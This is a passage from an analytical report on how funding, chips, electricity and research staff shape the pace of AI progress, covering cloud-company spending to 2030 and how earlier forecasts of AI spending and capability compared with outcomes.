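Ten times the money may buy much less than ten times the computing power. In GATE, for instance, expanding the world's stock of chips tenfold within a year raises the price of the new ones to 5.5 times the normal level. A single company can avoid some of this shortfall by outbidding its rivals, but then the rivals get fewer chips and the industry as a whole speeds up less. It also matters who gets the money. A company 20 months behind the leader would eventually catch up if it received a tenfold increase in funding, but that would do little to change when someone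 first builds transformative AI.

### What AI researchers expect from less money

AI researchers have tended to give money and computing power a larger role than they have in this model. The research group AI Impacts has asked them several times how much less AI capabilities would have progressed if the previous decade had gone differently. The table shows the median answers from its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

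| Imagined change over the decade | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if computing power quadruples every year, halving every year's budget delays progress by six months, or 5% of a decade. The median respondents said 40% and 35%. The gap is similar for the hardware question. If costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the same money buys a quarter as much computing power by the end of the decade. The loss equals one year's growth, or 10% of the decade's progress, but the respondents said 50% and 60%.

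Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. The 2016 survey asked people to think of progress in whatever way came naturally, and its example for researcher effort was someone who thinks half as many researchers would make half as much progress. Someone who counts discoveries will give a much larger answer than someone who counts months of delay. Also, only 59 to 71 people answered each 2016 question.

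AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with a much larger group. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents again thought the falling cost of computation mattered most. This time they ranked algorithmic progress, along with researcher effort, among the inputs that mattered least. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

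The surveys are therefore poor evidence about how many years sooner a given sum would bring transformative AI. They are better evidence of diminishing returns, since the median respondent in both earlier surveys thought that halving the number of researchers would reduce progress by much less than half. The 2023 answers were also fairly similar for all five inputs, which counts against treating cheap computation as the only one that matters.

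### How well the evidence supports the model

In the test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope fitted the 30 data points with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that all the points lay exactly on parallel straight lines. Every Llama 3.1 model learned from the same text, so the largest had less text relative to its size than the smaller ones. Whitfill and colleagues thought this was why the lines flattened at the top, so they replaced each model's actual training compute with the least compute that could have produced an equally good model with size and data in balance. This raised the R² to 0.949.

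A curve fits slightly better than the line, with an R² of 0.972. If the curve is right, each increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by a little less than the one before, and slower growth in computing power would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. Thirty points from two model families are too few to tell whether the line or the curve is right. The measurements also vary in quality, because the researchers tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally would and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

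More importantly, the test covers only half of the model. All the AI models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them shows the effect of more training compute, but not whether better algorithms come mainly from more experiments. In this model, almost half of the benefit of extra money comes from experiments that improve algorithms.

In the forecast built on OpenAI's spending projection, the delay to month-long tasks is longer at 80% reliability than at 50%, because greater reliability takes more effective compute and so more of the wait falls after growth slows. For example, if growth halves two years from now, a capability that was three years away arrives after four years, a delay of one year. A capability that was six years away arrives after ten, a delay of four. OpenAI's projection ends in 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth then continues at its 2029–2030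 rate, so the longest delays depend on an assumption about years that OpenAI did not project.

### When researchers matter as well as chips

The most serious objection to the model is that it rules out AI speeding up its own research. In the model, a company with a million AIs doing research would improve its algorithms no faster than a company with none if both had the same computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the equations.

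Accounting for human researchers changes the result little. In an appendix, the three researchers let research effort depend on both staff and computing power, with a weight of about two-thirds on staff. If staff keep growing about 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had been, while the growth of computing power halves, time horizons grow 45% more slowly, compared with 50% when staff are left out. A seven-month doubling time then becomes about thirteen months.

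By the same figures, if the company gets ten times the computing power but no additional staff, the capability arrives about 1.4 years sooner instead of 1.7. If it also gets ten times as many equally good researchers, the capability arrives about 2.1 years sooner, though the company might struggle to find that many.

The weight on staff is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of one-third on staff instead of two-thirds, ten times the computing power alone saves about 1.6 years, so the result is not very sensitive to the weight.

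The answer depends much more on whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. If they can, a company with millions of automated researchers could design its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. If they can't, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when relative prices change. Above 1, the inputs can largely replace each other, and at 0 a company needs them in fixed proportions.

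They got opposite answers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But models also grew, so each near-frontier experiment needed more computing power. If the relevant input is the number of these experiments, the price of each one rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

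Both estimates rest on just 27 observations, one per company per year, and on the rough assumption that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu assumed this because they had no yearly figures for research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments. Neither estimate would change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but both could if the true ratio changed over the decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could then be badly wrong.

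AI researchers' own opinions support the second answer. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from its survey of AI researchers that computing power is not an all-purpose means of influencing AI progress. The two findings are compatible because chips may become the main constraint once AI has made skilled labour abundant, even if many researchers today need people or grants more.

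If experiments are an essential input, a fixed stock of chips limits how much AI researchers can achieve, however many there are. AI progress could then accelerate without more chips only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, but Bloom and colleagues found that ideas got harder to find in other fields. Companies would still have to buy more computing power to keep up the pace. If AI researchers can replace experiments, acceleration requires only that λ/β be greater than 1. The estimate for OpenAI was 0.95, which is far too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below it.

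### When AI does the research

Cunningham and colleagues work out how much AI must help with research before progress sustains itself. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that keeping up the pace afterwards takes about twice the research effort. AI can supply all of that extra effort if each point raises research productivity by about 15%, so that 4.5 points roughly double it. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by about half, and an AI company has to make up the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

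They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The gain per point has been rising, and one sign of growing use is a report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, but the threshold isn't far away, since it is less than twice the present estimate.

Tadepalli distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of total research effort has to more than double both. If AI can't do some of the tasks, research has to wait for people to do them. If it can do nearly all of them but each copy needs a lot of computing power, the company can't run enough copies.

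Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. It never did in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and it did 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the 49% applies only if neither is a bottleneck. Many of the researchers Forethought interviewed considered experiments the main constraint, so the true probability may well be lower.

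An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to make only one of them more efficient. Even if that part comes to need almost no computing power, training will still need at least half as much as before, and further progress will depend on the other part. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms but improve less at work where training data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could bring a Superhuman AI Researcher much sooner but transformative AI only somewhat sooner.

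The value of extra money depends on whether AI research has passed the threshold. Below it, AI assistance makes every chip and researcher more productive, but it does the same for next year's larger budget. So if everything the company buys was quadrupling yearly, a sudden tenfold increase still saves about 1.7 years, although algorithms take longer to catch up. Revenue can add to the time saved, because more capable AI earns more money for chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating, though investors still fund most of the companies' spending in expectation of later returns.

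Once AI research becomes self-sustaining, an early advantage keeps growing. Extra money then matters mainly because it brings that point forward. If a tenfold increase in funding moves it from January 2030 to May 2028, everything that follows also starts 20 months earlier, and with more chips. Money that arrives later can only shorten the time left before transformative AI.

The same reasoning applies to a slowdown in spending. OpenAI's projected slowdown begins in about 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder is November 2027, so the slowdown would come too late to make much difference to his forecast if automated coding led quickly to self-sustaining research. Lifland's median date is January 2030, which would leave two years of progress when the slowdown began. At half the pace, that progress would take four years, moving his date to January 2032. The additional delay would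 probably be less than two years, because his group's model already includes a slowdown in the growth of computing power.

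## Can spending on AI keep growing?

The rest of the industry may not follow OpenAI's plan for a slowdown. Spending on AI will probably keep growing until 2030, but much more slowly than in 2026, when capital spending by the largest cloud companies almost doubled. Shortages of chips, memory and finished data centres already limit how much computing power the money buys, and the cloud companies can no longer pay for all their capital spending out of their own earnings.

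### Spending, revenue and computing power in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect this capital expenditure to reach $720–740 billion for the whole year. Some of it has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about three-quarters of capital expenditure by the five largest cloud companies, which include Oracle, was directly tied to AI.

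Published totals differ mainly because they cover different companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reaches $828 billion for 2026 by adding SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and using the top of each company's range. Either total is a fair guide to the world's supply of AI computing power, since Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

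OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from these cloud companies, but earn far less than the cloud companies invest. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Their combined revenue was about an eighth of what the four biggest spenders invested that quarter.

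Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue each grew by nearly half during the quarter, but Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and OpenAI's revenue has since stalled. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to trend.at's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal*'s sources largely blame slow initial uptake of OpenAI's newest model, so the stall may reflect competition between developers more than weaker demand for AI.

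Figures for computing power are less recent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers, meaning collections of AI chips on one campus that can train large models. From 2019 to early 2025, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, because each year they had about 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. Their cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance each year. The training compute of the most notable models has grown faster, four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Some of that growth probably came from longer training runs, which developers can't keep extending indefinitely.

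Research compute is harder to measure. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Their results imply that it grew three- to fourfold a year up to 2025.

### Chips, memory and buildings

AI developers are short of computing power even when they have the money to pay for it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, according to Rijo (2026). Anthropic said in its filing that such contracts cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. S&P Global (2026) reports that Google has also rented outside capacity at higher cost because it couldn't expand its own fast enough.

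Much of the extra spending goes to a few suppliers. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, names Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips. TSMC makes them and does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory so data can move quickly between them. The other three make memory. Klein finds that investment further up the supply chain is rising in response to shortages, but new factories take years to build.

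AI has so far been able to take memory from other products. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI's share could therefore double at most once more, even if phones and computers got no memory. After that, AI's supply could grow only as fast as total memory production. IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall again in 2027, which suggests it doesn't expect the shortage to end soon.

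If these shortages raise chip prices by 25%, a budget that grows by 50% buys only 20% more chips. A forecaster who converts dollars into chips at last year's prices will therefore overestimate the growth of computing power.

Construction also adds delay. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and Meta's leases on data centres in Texas and Louisiana don't begin until 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald. Companies therefore have to commit money years ahead. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026) that the five largest cloud companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounts for more than $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Anthropic has committed another $895 billion, equal to 13 years of its revenue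 at the third-quarter rate.

Almost half of Meta's $800 billion consists of data-centre leases that have yet to start and last up to 30 years, so these sums can't be read as annual budgets. But such commitments do mean that spending falls slowly after bad news. If investors lost confidence in 2027, there would probably be little effect on the number of chips in use until 2028 or 2029.

### Electricity and the outlook to 2030

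Pilz and colleagues, three of whom worked at Epoch AI, asked whether the growth of supercomputers could continue to 2030. In March 2025 the leading machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 0.3 gigawatts (GW) of power. If the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but expected electricity to be the main constraint because no existing industrial site uses anything like 9 GW. They suggested that developers might avoid this constraint by splitting a training run between several sites.

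Companies' plans since then roughly match the trend, which reaches 2 GW in late 2027. Microsoft expected to open its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2026 and later expand it to 2 GW, according to S&P Global (2025). Amazon designed Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic, to spread computing across several data centres. Amazon's cloud division added 3.8 GW across all its sites in twelve months, so it is no longer extraordinary for one company to acquire 9 GW over a few years, though getting it all to one place is still much harder.

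A shortage of electricity delays data centres more than it makes them unaffordable. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and only $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. Tripling the cost of that power infrastructure would raise the total by about a tenth. Developers can therefore afford to pay well above the usual price for their own power supply, and Anthropic's filing mentions arrangements for dedicated power generation. But developers still have to wait for equipment, grid connections and permits, and local opposition can prolong the wait.

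Finding enough electricity becomes harder when every company expands at once. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete 183 GW of AI data centres by 2032. By his figures for household consumption, they would use as much electricity as 156 million average American homes, more than the country has. Completing them over eight years would mean adding 23 GW a year, six times what Amazon's cloud division added. Electricity is therefore likely to become a tighter limit towards the end of the decade, even if companies can find enough for their largest projects before then.

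### Why spending cannot keep doubling

Cloud companies could increase AI spending more easily while they had large profits to divert into it. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 capital spending by the five largest will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. At the four companies Fitzgerald follows, free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to worries about this spending.

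Money for further growth has to come from higher revenue, lenders or shareholders. Cloud companies are already using more leases, joint ventures and private credit, which let other investors own the data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements can increase debt and make it harder to see who would bear the losses if demand fell short.

The size of the economy sets a more basic limit. The roughly $800 billion that the largest companies are investing in 2026 equals 0.8% of a world GDP of $100 trillion. If their spending grows by a factor g each year while GDP grows by 3%, the time until it reaches a share L of world GDP is

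years = ln(L / 0.8%) / ln(g / 1.03)

| Annual growth in spending | Years to reach 2% of world GDP | Years to reach 5% | Years to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 | 9.5 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

If AI spending doubled every year, it would reach a twentieth of world output by 2029 and a quarter by about 2031. The world's total investment, including homes, roads and factories, is now roughly a quarter of output. These dates depend little on the exact starting point. If world GDP were 20% larger, spending would reach each share only about three months later.

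Past investment booms suggest a limit on AI spending well below a quarter of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection requires $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of American GDP each year. Relative to the economy, that would be a larger boom than the building of the country's canals, railways, electricity networks or highways.

Even a boom of that size leaves limited room for growth. The largest cloud companies spent $416 billion in 2025 and will spend about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Subtracting both from the $10.3 trillion leaves about $9.1 trillion for the next six years, enough for spending to grow by about 20% a year, compared with 87% in 2026. The calculation is rough because these companies also invest abroad and other companies invest in American data centres.

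AI could raise the ceiling on spending by making the economy grow much faster, as it does in Davidson's model and GATE. But that growth would come only after AI had begun to transform the economy, so it can't pay for the investment needed to reach that point.

### A spending path for a forecast

Financial analysts expect spending to rise once more and then level off. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1 to $1.2 trillion in each of the three years after that. The 2027 forecast fits what the companies told investors in October. Amazon, for instance, expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. The later figures may well be too low, since in December 2025 forecasters expected the five largest cloud companies to spend just over $600 billion in 2026, about $200 billion less than now seems likely.

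Computing power keeps growing even if spending is flat, because each year's new chips add to those already in use. The table below gives rough estimates for the largest cloud companies under four spending paths. The estimates assume that chips last six years, which is the useful life Google gives for its servers. They also assume that each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before, and that chips take a constant share of capital spending. On all four paths, the companies spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, and their total computing power grows 2.2-fold in 2026 and doubles in 2027.

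| Spending after 2027 | Spending in 2030 | Growth of computing power in 2028 | Growth of computing power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the 2026 level | $0.8 trillion | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Follows the analysts' consensus | $1.2 trillion | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Grows 20% a year | $1.9 trillion | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Grows 50% a year | $3.7 trillion | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |

Spending growth of 20% a year is a reasonable central assumption. It allows for analysts having been too cautious, but is far below the 50% needed to keep doubling computing power. Even if spending fell sharply, computing power would still grow by about 40% a year, as long as chips kept improving and existing ones stayed in use. A government-funded surge would add to spending in either case.

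The leading developers' spending can grow faster than the industry's total for a while if they take a larger share of it. The $200 billion supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would cost only a sixth of the consensus budget for that year, so the industry could afford it even if total spending had stopped growing. But if the cost kept rising 1.9-fold a year, the leading machine of 2033 would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than the entire 2030 budget. Training runs could therefore keep growing on trend for a few years after total spending slows, but probably not far into the 2030s.

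### Does a slowdown make later arrival less likely?

Lifland thinks the yearly chance of transformative AI falls once investment slows. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AI needs between one and 100 million times today's effective compute, and considers each of the eight factors of ten in that range equally likely. If computing power quadruples every year and algorithms keep pace, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. That is 1.17 factors of ten, which gives a 15% chance of arrival each year. If computing power only doubles each year, the chance falls to 7%.

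If growth slows after two years, the forecaster should give a 29% chance of arrival within two years and 44% within four, compared with 59% within four if growth continues. If transformative AI hasn't arrived when the slowdown starts, it has a 10% chance of arriving in the following year, compared with 21% under continued growth. A forecaster can accept this reasoning and still think that transformative AI is probably far away, because the reasoning depends only on the next few years covering more of the range than later years will.

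People who expect progress to continue can point to revenue growth. If cloud companies invest $1.2 trillion every year in equipment that wears out, AI eventually has to earn at least that much a year to pay for it. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned at an annual rate of $108 billion, about an eleventh of that and more than five times their rate a year earlier. If their revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach $1.2 trillion in about 18 months. If it only doubled each year, it would take three and a half years. The cloud companies also earn money from AI, which lowers the amount the two developers must bring in, but salaries and running costs raise it.

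Revenue could therefore plausibly support spending of about $1.2 trillion a year before 2030. For spending to keep doubling, revenue would have to double too, and it would soon be a large share of GDP. That could happen if AI took over much of the work that employers now pay people to do, but a forecaster who assumes this is assuming much of the economic change whose timing the forecast is meant to predict.

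Automated research is a better reason to doubt that a slowdown in spending would slow AI progress, but the evidence is mixed on whether automated researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

Cloud companies' plans for 2028 will show whether spending is levelling off as analysts expect, and the price of short-term computing power should help explain why. If the price stays high while spending levels off, supply is the problem, and growth could recover as new factories and power stations open. If the price falls sharply and developers try to get out of their commitments, demand has probably been weaker than expected, and the slowdown is likely to last longer. If revenue grows faster than capital spending for another year or two, that would support the view that AI will pay for its own expansion. The third quarter of 2026 fits that view, and OpenAI's flat autumn is weak evidence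 against it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs of automated research that should make planners reconsider longer timelines: AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, and more than half of AI research being substantially automated. The evidence would be stronger if capabilities kept improving at the same rate after growth in research compute had slowed. Fast progress in 2026 can't provide that evidence, because computing power is still growing fast.

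## Did forecasters foresee the growth in spending and capability?

Most forecasters underestimated both AI spending and AI capability. The main exception is *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than has happened so far. A capability forecast can be too low because developers invest more than the forecaster expected, or because the same investment yields more. AI spending is already too large a share of the world economy to grow a hundredfold, so forecasters are unlikely to underestimate it as badly as they once did, but they could easily misjudge the yield again, in either direction.

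### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, according to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The median among the tournament's experts, some of whom specialised in other catastrophic risks, was $60 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest run had already reached $60 million in 2023.

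The superforecasters were further off about later growth. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million for the largest run in 2050. Yet Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, released in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling about every nine and a half months.

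Many participants started from current training costs and applied a modest multiplier. They argued that these costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting back, and that developers were running out of text to train on. Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the cost of a large run, but developers used these gains to train much bigger models. Participants with higher forecasts started from company budgets and past megaprojects, and pointed to competition between rich companies. The question also covered unreleased models, though the superforecasters seem to have made little allowance for them.

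The forecasters also underestimated algorithmic progress, though by a smaller margin. They expected the computing power needed for a given result on an image-recognition test to halve every 1.6 years, but Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 that it was halving every nine months. Cotra had expected a halving time of two to three and a half years, but her figure is less directly comparable because she was forecasting progress towards transformative AI rather than on one narrow task.

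Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts into a 2023 Epoch AI model that estimates training requirements from the way language models improve with scale. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions, and most would have rejected the model. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as world GDP growth of more than 15% in a year.

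The tournament also covered four tests of AI capability. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

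### Cotra's spending path

In 2020, Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. She thought this was consistent with recent growth in training costs and with what a company like Google could afford. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen sharply, she thought this spending was a little less likely.

Cotra's figure was about twice the cost of Grok 4. But she expected spending to double only every two and a half years from then on, far more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. If training costs have followed Epoch AI's trend since Grok 4, they will pass her forecast around the end of 2026. She set the starting level too high and the growth rate too low, and for now these errors roughly cancel out.

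Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much less accurate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares her and Davidson's assumptions with later data. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, but they improved threefold. Dividing effective compute growth by algorithmic improvement gives the growth in training compute, which they expected to be about 2.8-fold a year and which was 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about three-quarters of the underestimate.

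Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined task more easily than a general ability. But later research suggested that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy gains. Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model.

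### Eighteen months of forecasts

More recent forecasts have also been too low overall, even though the forecasters knew about ChatGPT and the investment that followed it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He also found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

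Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached about $100 billion by July. That is an error of around half a year, which is small beside some of the errors about capabilities. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and made these predictions for the end of 2026:

| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
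|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 6 hours | More than 3 hours by April 2026, and on track for 6 |
| Annualised revenue of the frontier developers | $225 billion | About $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 |

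Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, so the 94% score came more than three years early. But his revenue forecast now looks too high, because OpenAI's revenue was flat through the autumn.

Todd gives two reasons for his low benchmark forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, so progress that looks slow at first can soon produce large jumps.

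Progress in research mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

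People who follow AI closely did better over 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through the AI Digest website's newsletter and social media, forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (88% forecast, 81% actual), and too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual).

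But forecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an outdated starting figure. Still, many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

### AI 2027 and the case that forecasters expected too much

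*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made numerical predictions for the following months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with events and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. In July, a preliminary analysis using more data raised the figure to about 75%.

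The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. AI's speed-up of software research was also behind, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate for the start of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, such as coding agents changing programmers' work while personal assistants were slow to gain users.

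Whether time horizons grew as fast as forecast depends on which forecast is used. They grew at 66% of the pace in the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model at the scenario's speed.

The overall figure depends on how the group combines its predictions. Averaging by category, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the better measure, gave 58–66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the group's range was 70–90%, but it had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which AI had done poorly. Dropping them may explain part of the apparent improvement.

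If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of falling within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in computing power and staff, which would move this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so somewhat slower progress is compatible with their own forecasts.

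Revenue is the part of the scenario that was too cautious. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Was the mistake about money or about what it bought?

| Forecast | Money invested | What the money yielded |
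|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Too high for 2025, with too little growth afterwards | Algorithmic progress far too low |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Far too low | Capabilities too low |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | No forecast | Benchmarks mostly close, revenue far too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | About right | Capabilities too high, revenue too low |
| Todd, August 2025 | No forecast | Benchmarks far too low, revenue probably too high |

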